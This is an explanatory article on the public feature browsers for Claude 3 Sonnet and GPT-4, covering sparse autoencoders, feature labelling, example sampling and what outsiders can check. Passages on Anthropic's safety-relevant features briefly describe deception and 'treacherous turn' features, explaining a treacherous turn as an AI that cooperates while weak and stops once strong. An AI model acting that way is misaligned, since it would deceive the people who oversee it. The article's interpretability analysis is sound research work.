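# Public Feature Browsers for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: What Outsiders Can Check

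## What a feature browser shows

A feature browser is a public web page that shows selected internal features of a language model and texts that activate them. A feature is, roughly, a pattern inside the model that responds to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a browser for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI published one for GPT-4. Both models are closed, so only the developer can inspect their weights (the numbers that training sets) or their internal activity as they run. Outsiders have to rely on what the two companies chose to show. How much a reader can learn from them depends on how researchers extract the features, how they pick the examples, and what they claim based on those examples.

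### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes long lists of numbers for each token. Each number is an activation, and the list at one point in the model is an activation vector. The obvious way to interpret a model is to pick a single neuron, which is one position in such a list, and see which texts make its activation large.

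Interpreting a model's neurons one at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons. These directions overlap, so reading off one concept also picks up a little of any other that is present. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this interference stays small if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

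A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on activation vectors collected from the large one. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and an offset that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. In words: measure how well **x** lines up with what feature *i* looks for, and if the match is too poor, count the feature as absent. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

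$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each feature *i* has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The rebuilt vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation, plus a fixed offset **b**.

Training has to keep the rebuilt vector close to the original while leaving most features at zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did this by adding a penalty that grows with the feature activations. For GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used a simpler rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The GPT-4 paper calls features "latents". An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned.

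In a toy example with invented numbers, a model has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: the Golden Gate Bridge, with direction (1, 0); Arabic script, with direction (−0.5, 0.87); and DNA sequences, with direction (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with all offsets at zero. A passage in Arabic produces the activation vector (−1, 1.73). Both neurons are active, and neither alone identifies the script. The vector's dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU removes the negative ones, leaving only Arabic script, with strength 2. Doubling the Arabic direction reconstructs the original vector exactly, apart from rounding.

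If an Arabic sentence about the bridge has both features at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 0.5 for each, so it identifies the right two features but at half their strength. If all three features occur together equally, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish that text from an empty one, as Shi and colleagues show for the same geometry. The scheme works to the extent that the features rarely occur together.

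Nothing in this training rewards features that a person can understand. To test whether people could understand the one-layer model's features, Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score neurons and features without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The annotator was a co-author of the paper, and the sample was 162 features and neurons.

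### What is on the page

The page for a feature typically has a number, a short label and a set of text snippets. The number only shows where the feature is stored. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is 34M/31164353, where the first part identifies the dictionary (the one with about 34 million features) and the second the position in it. The snippets are fragments of ordinary text with each token coloured by how strongly the feature responds to it. Anthropic's colours run from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. The snippets are often top-activating examples, the texts in a dataset that activate the feature most strongly.

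Most of the information is in the snippets. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the GPT-4 browser, shows a feature labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". The snippets below the label include a parent's reassurance to a toddler, a programmer's remark that every real system has warts, and a passage on churches corrupted by imperfect people. They share hardly any vocabulary, and a reader has to look at several before the label makes sense.

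Some pages add statistics. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts feature pages for dozens of models with public weights, provides many. Its page for feature 6282 in a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, shows which text collection supplied the examples, the feature's activation density (2.814%), and which next tokens the feature makes more likely. GPT-3.5 labeled the feature "phrases related to technical descriptions or explanations". The tokens that the feature promotes most include "enhagen", "corrid" and "happiest", which have no obvious connection with the label.

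### Where labels come from

An autoencoder doesn't name the features it finds, so a person or a program has to label them afterwards. A person who does this carefully runs a series of small experiments. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it activated there too. They then tried the same misspelling in an English sentence, in case the feature responded to typos in general, and it did not activate. It did activate on division by zero and on invalid input, and they settled on "errors in code" as the label. Each test required them to run the model on text they chose.

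Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so most labels come from automated interpretability, in which language models both write and score the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely applicable version for open models. They first recorded every feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They then gave a scoring model the description and a set of new texts, and asked it to identify which texts activated the feature. If it succeeds, the description has some predictive value. They put the cost of the descriptions at about $200 per million features.

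The label depends heavily on which snippets the explainer sees. The explainer tends to write a concise label when it sees only the top-activating snippets, but that label misses much of the other text that activates the feature. If it sees snippets from every level of activation, it can write a label so broad that it means little.

An explanation's score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly under an earlier method, because it included all the cases where the feature activates and the method hardly penalised it for including others. Rare features are hard to score for a different reason. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random set of test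 texts will probably contain neither, in which case the score can't be used to judge the label.

### Degrees of access

Publishers differ in how much of this they release. Screenshots in a paper show the least, because the authors choose both the feature and the few snippets. A browser of selected features shows more. The reader can open pages that the paper never discusses, but only for features the publisher put online. The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 browsers are both of this type. When the programmer Simon Willison tried the GPT-4 browser on the day of its release, he found a notice that only 65,536 features were available (Willison 2024).

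A browser of all features lets readers look beyond the examples selected for a paper. Bricken and colleagues published one for their one-layer model, covering every feature in 90 dictionaries. They pointed out that a sceptical reader could sort the list by "random" and repeat their assessment on an unbiased sample.

Even there, the publisher chooses the texts. But Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, describes a live test that lets readers try their own text on any feature the site hosts. With such a test, an outsider could have done the "rihgt" experiments.

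A publisher gives outsiders the most access by releasing downloadable weights for both the autoencoder and the model it was trained on, because the autoencoder takes the model's activations as input. Anyone with both sets can choose the texts, recompute every activation, rerun the labelling and alter features while the model runs. OpenAI released its autoencoders for GPT-2 small, whose weights were already public, but for GPT-4 it released the browser instead.

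### What the research claims

Papers on features make several kinds of claim, and evidence for one kind may not support another. Zhang and Wang's main distinction is between properties of a single feature and properties of the whole dictionary. The browsers for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 come with six kinds of claim, covering both types of property. The question for each browser is which of these claims a reader can use it to test.

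- A feature for some concept exists. This is the most modest claim, and it is easy to over-read. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature related to deception does not make a model deceptive, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.
- Its label is specific. Specificity is how often the named concept is present when the feature is active. (In medicine the word means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test clears.) Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active, so a single figure for specificity can hide a lot.
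- It is sensitive. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present. The same Arabic feature misses some instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature activates instead. With the label "stop", the feature for "don't stop" would be perfectly specific and very insensitive. Gao and colleagues measure the same two things from the side of the label, so what they call a label's recall corresponds to specificity here, and its precision to sensitivity.
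- Most features are interpretable. This concerns the typical feature, and examples that authors picked for their clarity cannot support it. Bricken and colleagues say outright that they cherry-picked the features they analysed in detail, which is why they ran the blinded scoring as well.
- The dictionary is complete, in that it has a feature for every concept the model represents. Anthropic looked, for instance, for a feature for each London borough. Evidence here has to include what is missing, and a page about a feature that was found cannot show that.
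- Features cause behaviour. A feature could respond reliably to a concept and play no part in what the model then writes, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. The usual test is steering: set the feature to a chosen value while the model runs, and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

A browser can illustrate any of these claims without giving the reader a way to check it. For example, the page for feature 34M/31164353, which is claimed to be specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, might show the 20 strongest examples in the dataset, all of them about the bridge. These would make clear what "a Golden Gate Bridge feature" means. But the same 20 snippets would appear if the feature also responded more weakly to other bridges and monuments, and Templeton and colleagues report that it does. To check the claim, the reader would have to sample at random from all the texts that activate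 the feature, even weakly, and count how many concern the bridge.

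## What Anthropic released for Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic released a long web paper by Templeton and colleagues, a browser that opened when a reader clicked on a feature's number, and an interactive map of related features. (A PDF of the paper followed on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.) Anthropic announced that it had extracted "millions of features" from the model's middle layer, but the paper doesn't give the number that a reader could open. The page for the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed random examples as well as the 20 strongest, though Anthropic drew the random ones in a way that makes it hard to tell how often the feature responds to the bridge.

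### Three dictionaries from one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream's vectors are shorter than those inside the layers, so training on them takes less compute. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected it to have interesting abstract features.

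| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) | Listed in the safety appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 22 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 0 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 68 |

A feature counted as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Nearly two-thirds of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead by this test, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Adding up the live features across all three dictionaries would count many concepts more than once, because the dictionaries overlap. For example, the smallest has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven with narrower meanings.

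On average, fewer than 300 features are active per token, and the reconstruction accounts for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features don't capture the remaining variance, which is up to 35%, so a feature browser can't show what it contains.

### Which features had pages

Readers could click through to the features the paper discusses. An appendix lists 90 features that the authors thought might be relevant to safety, under headings such as "Power-seeking behavior" and "Representations of Self". Claude wrote most of the short descriptions, and the authors wrote the rest.

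Templeton and colleagues mainly found features by giving the model a short text on a subject and checking which features were most active on a particular word. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. When the most active features had more to do with punctuation or wording than with the subject, the researchers used several texts and kept only the features active on all of them, often dropping any that were also active on unrelated texts. They found other features among the neighbours of ones they already had, or by estimating which features most affected a given answer. To find a feature for unsafe code, they fitted a simple classifier that separated secure programs from vulnerable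 ones by their feature activations.

Each of these methods requires running Sonnet and an autoencoder, except finding neighbours, which requires only the autoencoder's weights. A reader could see the search results but couldn't repeat the search. The list also doesn't show how common such features are. It has 14 entries on weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks because the researchers were interested in those subjects, and a search on an unrelated subject might have found just as many.

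The four showcase features in "Scaling Monosemanticity" respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Anthropic chose them because their meanings were straightforward enough for a language model to score reliably. The paper discloses this selection and warns that the four don't represent the rest.

Outsiders may have been able to browse features that nobody had selected. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), a blog post about the release, a reader wrote that the browser's "Feature Catalog" page offered 1,000 randomly selected features from each of the three dictionaries. Someone replied that they had clicked on a feature shortly after the release and seen only a job advertisement. Anthropic may have added the random features later, or the second commenter may have clicked on something else. The first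 comment links to feature 1M/120374, which doesn't appear in the paper's text, so the browser does seem to have included some features that the paper didn't discuss.

If the comment is right, readers could open 3,000 random features, or about one for every 5,000 live ones. This would have been the most useful part of the browser for anyone who wanted to know what a typical feature is like, but oddly, the paper doesn't mention it. The comment doesn't say whether Anthropic excluded dead features from the draw. If it didn't, about 650 of the 1,000 features from the largest dictionary would be dead.

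A random selection of features is of little help to someone looking for a particular one. The 2024 blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* listed features from the smallest dictionary that seemed to have no counterpart in the largest. A commenter was 80% confident of finding counterparts for at least some of them with access to Anthropic's map of all the features, but added that outsiders couldn't look without Anthropic's support.

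The public map covered selected neighbourhoods of features. It placed features from all three dictionaries close together if their directions were similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further out, and the one for the Isle of Skye was further still. The paper describes three neighbourhoods in detail, around the bridge, immunology and inner conflict, and mentions that the interactive version has more, but it doesn't give the number of neighbourhoods or of features in them. Readers could use the map to move from a feature in the paper to ones it didn't discuss, but only from the starting points that Anthropic provided.

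### How Anthropic drew the examples

For each feature in the paper, Templeton and colleagues show a few snippets that they considered representative of its top 20 texts. Clicking the feature's number led to a larger random set in the browser. They drew this set by dividing the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into buckets of equal width and sampling at random within each one. They don't say how many buckets they used or how many examples they took from each.

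A hypothetical feature with a maximum activation of 10 might have five buckets: 0 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on. A page with the same number of examples from each bucket would show weak and strong activations equally, even if nearly all the feature's activations were below 2. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests labeling each bucket with its share of the total, for instance "0.4% of activations". The page doesn't give these shares, so readers can't weight the buckets properly or treat the examples as a frequency-weighted sample, in which common activation levels appear more often.

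The browser also had no texts on which a feature was entirely inactive. Its snippets contained inactive tokens, but each snippet was included because the feature was active somewhere in it. Templeton and colleagues explain that they treat inactivity as the default, and activity as the thing to understand, because features are so rarely active. This is reasonable for working out what a feature means, but a reader who wants to know its sensitivity also needs to see texts where it should have been active and wasn't.

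The texts came from the Pile (excluding its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. Neither included conversations in the format that Anthropic had used to turn Sonnet into an assistant. The authors warn that the examples may therefore poorly represent features related to such conversations. For example, feature 1M/80091 is active on a wide range of conversations with Sonnet, and the authors speculate that it plays an important role in Sonnet's assistant persona. Its snippets contain a job interview, a game character and a talkative host. They show what the feature responds to in scripts and forum posts, but readers cannot use them to check its role in Sonnet's conversations.

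Anthropic picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Although the autoencoders were trained only on text, some features also respond to images. For example, a feature for backdoors in code is active on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These photographs show that the feature can respond to images, but readers can't tell from them which other images activate it. Anthropic also found features that were strongly active on many images regardless of content. When searching for features related to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, it excluded these by filtering out any feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

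### Checking labels against examples

Despite these gaps, a reader could sometimes learn something by comparing a feature's label with its examples. In the main text, Templeton and colleagues introduce feature 34M/25499719 as related to the production of biological weapons. The appendix describes the same feature as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons", which is quite a different thing to find in a model. The snippets in the paper include remarks that biological agents are hard to detect and that someone could modify them to cause more disease. They read like public information about a danger, which fits the appendix's description better.

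Another feature, 34M/29589962, appears in the main text under "treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI system that has cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. None of the snippets is about AI. They describe a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover, an online platform that adds advertising once it dominates the market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. They support the appendix's description, "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", but don't show whether the feature has anything to do with Sonnet's own plans.

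A reader can reject a badly fitting label this way without access to the model. Anthropic ran its own tests to find out whether a label fits everything a feature does.

### The paper's own tests

**Specificity.** Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations of each showcase feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, to score how well the text fitted the feature's description. The scale had four steps:

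- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text around them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

Anthropic's researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Texts with strong activations all scored as highly consistent with the description, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker. They suggest several possible reasons. A weak activation might represent low confidence or a related idea, such as another San Francisco landmark. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong. The researchers weren't too concerned about the lowest scores because they thought very weak activations mean little. Some outside readers disputed this view.

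The paper shows the results as charts, with a few examples, but doesn't include the scored texts or the individual scores. Readers can't get these from the browser, because its snippets came from the public collections, while the 1,000 activations came from the autoencoders' training data. A reader could apply the published scale to the snippets on a feature's page, but this would be a new test on different texts, and the reader would still need to know how common each activation level is to calculate an overall score.

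**Sensitivity** was much harder to measure, because Anthropic had no unbiased way of generating texts about a concept. As a basic check on the bridge feature, it ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. In each of the six sentences shown, which include Chinese, Russian and Greek ones, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. Here Anthropic did publish the texts, with the activations in colour. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to English spelling. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence names its subject as plainly as possible, so the check doesn't show how often the feature misses a passing or indirect reference.

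Early in the paper, the authors defer strong claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later section that compares features with neurons. They scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons by automated interpretability, using Claude 3 Opus both to write the explanations and to score them. The features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also scored higher than random neurons on the specificity scale. When the authors inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, they found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

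Anthropic also checked that the features weren't just copies of neurons from earlier layers. In a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those neurons.

Because the features were selected at random, this is the paper's best evidence about features in general. But the result only compares features with neurons, and a feature can be easier to explain than a neuron and still be hard to explain, so it doesn't establish that most features are interpretable. Mowshowitz asked a similar question: "How much of this is kind of a demo, versus showing us typical results?" He noted that he hadn't seen a claim that the researchers could take random live features and consistently work out what they were. The paper has histograms of the scores but doesn't identify the 100 features, and its text doesn't say which dictionary they came from. A reader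 could have used the random catalogue to do a similar assessment by eye, though on different features and without the neurons for comparison.

**Completeness.** To test whether a dictionary had a feature for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely counted, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not.

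Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the authors found features for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of 32) in their largest dictionary. The method may have missed a few, for example if a borough's feature was only the sixth most active or if Sonnet explained it badly. The result is still strong evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, and it is more convincing because it goes against the authors' interests.

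They then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The main factor was how often the name occurs in text. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. (Something that rare would probably not turn up in the 10 million tokens used to identify dead features, so a few of the features that count as dead may just be very rare.)

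A missing feature doesn't mean the model lacks the information. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that the model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The paper's counts of names come from searching for the word with a space on either side, which inflates the figure for an element like lead, whose name has other meanings.

The paper summarizes all this, and its text doesn't list which boroughs have a feature. The browser is particularly unhelpful here because a reader who looks for Hackney and finds nothing can't tell whether the dictionary lacks a Hackney feature or Anthropic didn't put it online.

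**Influence on answers.** In one example, Anthropic asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. To see which features mattered, Anthropic set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely the model became to choose "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take.

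*Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this a "somewhat cherry-picked example". For some other prompts, the method mainly found features for the wording of the question or the answer, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happens in other layers.

In the same experiment, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this example and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect on the answer was just 0.12. The colours on a feature's page in the browser are therefore a poor guide to how much the feature contributes to what Sonnet writes.

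### What Anthropic left out

Templeton and colleagues deliberately withheld some details because, they explain, Sonnet is proprietary for reasons of both safety and competition. They don't report its size, they leave the units off certain plots, and they use a simplified tokenizer, so the coloured tokens may not match the ones the model processes. Without the model's size, it is hard to say how large the dictionaries are relative to the model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that the largest dictionary has between about 1,100 and 2,800 features per dimension of the residual stream, depending on the guess about Sonnet's design.

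Anthropic also left out some examples because they were offensive. The main text has no examples for features that respond to slurs and hatred, but the appendix lists them, with a warning about what the pages contain. Anthropic chose not to link to the examples for a general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit card theft, violence and abuse, because the content was too unpleasant. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in Sonnet's refusal. It may well be the feature listed in the appendix as 1M/954062, "harm and abuse, including drug-related harm, credit card theft", but a reader can't be sure because the main text doesn't give its number.

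"Scaling Monosemanticity" states that its results don't show that any of the 90 listed features is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. It also says that Anthropic's researchers have no principled way to measure how good a dictionary is. They think the number of features they found is probably orders of magnitude short of the total. They expect that extracting all the features from all the layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

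## What OpenAI released for GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI published a paper by Gao and colleagues, code, and a browser called a feature visualizer. The browser covered GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but OpenAI released the autoencoders only for GPT-2 small. Readers could open 65,536 of GPT-4's features, about 0.4% of the dictionary, and could jump to a random one. That is far more than readers reported finding for Claude 3 Sonnet, but OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen them. It warned that many of the features would make little sense.

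### The dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, whereas Anthropic had used the midpoint. They wanted a layer that would contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. They rescaled every activation vector to the same length before encoding it, so a feature's strength depends on the vector's direction, not its original length.

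Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. That leaves about 15 million live features, somewhat more than the 12 million that Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size, though a live feature can still be meaningless. Gao and colleagues attribute the low share of dead features to two changes. They started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that it initially responded to the pattern it would help to reconstruct. They also flagged features that had been inactive for a long time (typically 10 million tokens) and trained them to reconstruct whatever the active features had missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features died in their tests.

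The dictionary was also unfinished, because OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving.

The text came in pieces of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, so a feature that depends on something several pages earlier could not appear. Gao and colleagues concede that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a later OpenAI dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o using pieces of 1,024 tokens.

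Keeping only the *k* strongest features on each token removes many weak activations, which tend to be the least coherent, so a random example is more likely to fit the feature's main meaning. But a feature can match a text fairly well and still count as inactive because *k* others match better, and a list of active examples leaves out such texts. On GPT-2 small, a larger *k* made features harder to describe with simple word patterns, although it gave better results on some other measures. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet know which *k* was best for interpretability.

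### What readers could open

Willison's short post is the best description of the browser in use. The front page highlighted some interesting features, and an "I'm feeling lucky" button took the reader to a random one. The notice about the 65,536 features also said that the activations shown were for text from the Pile, not OpenAI's internal training data.

The share of features that readers could open is easy to work out:

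$$\frac{65{,}536}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.41\%$$

Both numbers are probably powers of two, as autoencoder sizes usually are. If "16 million" means 2²⁴, the browser included exactly one of every 256 features.

The button is more useful than the front page for judging the dictionary, because OpenAI picked the front-page features for being interesting and visitors could reach the typical ones only with the button. Gao and colleagues remark in an appendix that "Typical features are not of particular interest", which is a sensible view for someone looking for, say, a profanity feature.

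The notice about the Pile makes the pages weaker evidence of what the features represent, because the autoencoder learned its features from one collection of text and the browser illustrated them with another. The version of the Pile that OpenAI used leaves out five parts of the original, including two collections of books and two of subtitles. The page for a film dialogue feature, for example, might have looked vague only because the texts that activate it most strongly were missing. Anthropic's browser had a similar problem with conversations.

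### What OpenAI didn't explain

OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether a page showed the strongest examples, random ones or both. It wrote only that "we visualize a given feature by showing documents where it activates". When Gao and colleagues judge features informally in the paper, they discuss random activations and end by inviting readers to explore the viewer. This suggests that the pages had random examples but doesn't confirm it, and Willison doesn't describe the layout of a page.

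It is also unclear from Gao and colleagues' paper whether the GPT-4 pages showed a feature's effect on the model's output. They write that the effects of ablating a feature (setting it to zero) are often interpretable, and refer readers to the visualizer, so at least some pages must have shown these effects. But the experiment they then describe used GPT-2 small.

OpenAI's code repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, includes the viewer's source code, so a programmer could look up the page layout there. The code might not show how OpenAI chose the features, and neither the announcement nor the paper explains it. OpenAI could have taken the first 65,536 by index number, drawn them at random, or filtered them.

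A little indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI released the first 65,536 features in the dictionary's list. The number is 2¹⁶, a natural place for a programmer to cut off a list. A quality threshold would hardly ever leave exactly that many, though OpenAI could have ranked the features and kept the top 65,536. Willison mentions only one index number, 5140. If the viewer kept the dictionary's own numbering, 5140 also suggests the first 65,536, because only about one in 250 features drawn at random from the 16 million would have a number below 65,536. If OpenAI renumbered the features for the viewer, 5140 is not evidence either way.

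The first 65,536 features might have been nearly as good as a random sample. Training starts with the features pointing in random directions, so a feature's position in the list should be unrelated to its meaning, unless OpenAI sorted the list afterwards. If the sample was close to random, readers could have generalized from what they found, within the usual limits of sampling.

Filtering would be a bigger problem, and readers could have tested for one kind, the removal of dead features. With 7% of features dead, an unfiltered set of 65,536 would contain about 4,600 dead ones, whose pages should have been empty or nearly so. Someone who pressed the random button 100 times would expect to land on about seven of these. The chance of landing on none is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%, so a run without any would be good evidence that OpenAI had removed the dead features or that the button skipped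 them. The test wouldn't show whether OpenAI had also removed confusing live features or held some back as offensive.

### OpenAI's criticisms of its own result

OpenAI announced "16 million oft-interpretable patterns" in GPT-4. It didn't say how many of them were interpretable, and it listed several reasons for caution further down the same page.

According to the announcement, many features are still difficult to interpret, because some activate without any clear pattern and others also activate on texts unrelated to the concept they usually represent. Anyone could partly check this in the browser by pressing the random button repeatedly and counting how many of the feature pages made sense.

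Even for OpenAI's chosen example, the feature for things being flawed, most but not all of the snippets clearly fit the label. One is from a passage on visual perception, about how wonderfully sharp and three-dimensional the world looks, and includes the exclamation "What perfection!" Perhaps the feature responds to any talk of perfection, whether or not the thing described is perfect. Alternatively, the snippet starts mid-passage, so the part OpenAI cut off may have mentioned a flaw. A reader can notice the mismatch on the page, but would have to run GPT-4 on new sentences to explain it.

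**Typical activations are often unclear.** Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the random activations of their features, "especially in GPT-4", are not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning tied to a single concept. This is a problem with activations and not just with a group of bad features, since a feature can have a clear meaning in its strongest examples and still be puzzling on most of the texts where it is active. The paper gives no figure for the fraction and doesn't define "adequately". Readers could have estimated the fraction only if the GPT-4 pages included random activations and not just the strongest ones.

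The problem was apparently milder in GPT-2 small, where Gao and colleagues thought most features were interpretable even on random activations. In GPT-4 they tended to find more complex features, such as ones for algebraic rings or for the same concept in several languages. Readers who tried the GPT-2 pages first may well have overestimated how interpretable the GPT-4 dictionary is.

**OpenAI states that there is no good way to check interpretations.** This applied to its own researchers as well as to outsiders. Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad labels, like "stop" for the "don't stop" feature, create an "illusion" of interpretability. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Using GPT-4 to check for it was too expensive, so they used a cheaper method that describes features as short word patterns.

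This method starts with a text that activates a feature and cuts tokens from the beginning to find the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones matter. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the resulting pattern predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are correct. One feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its pattern was almost always right but missed nearly half the cases. Another scored 0.06 and 0.05, so its pattern explained almost nothing about when the feature activates.

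The results that Gao and colleagues report from this test are for GPT-2 small. The same is true of most of the paper's tests of individual features:

| Test | Results for GPT-2 small | Results for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction using the reconstruction | Yes | Yes |
| Best single feature for each of 61 classification tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Precision and recall of word patterns | Yes | No |
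| How widely ablating a feature affects the output | Yes | No |
| Steering | Yes, informally | No |

In the steering test, the researchers set a profanity feature in GPT-2 small to negative values, and the model produced much less profanity. For GPT-4, OpenAI only announced plans to test steering in its frontier models. The GPT-4 browser therefore came with almost no published evidence that its features affect the model's behaviour.

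The classification test is the paper's main evidence that the GPT-4 dictionary contains particular concepts. For each of 61 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is alive, Gao and colleagues found the single feature that best predicted the answer. The best features did better than the best individual numbers in the residual stream, and their scores improved throughout training. This is encouraging because the features were not trained to answer these questions. But the researchers call the measure quite noisy and say it depends on strong assumptions about which concepts a model ought to have.

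Readers couldn't use the browser to repeat this test, partly because the paper's text doesn't identify the winning features. The researchers also used each feature's value before applying the rule that keeps the top *k*, so a winning feature's value might have indicated the answer on texts where the feature counted as inactive. The browser's examples of texts where the feature was active wouldn't include those texts.

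The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025 has the same GPT-4 figures and list of limitations in its main text. In a new caption, they note that the word patterns leave most of what the autoencoder reconstructs unexplained. When the researchers ran GPT-2 small on values predicted from the patterns instead of the real feature activations, it still did better than a baseline that predicts each token from the one before.

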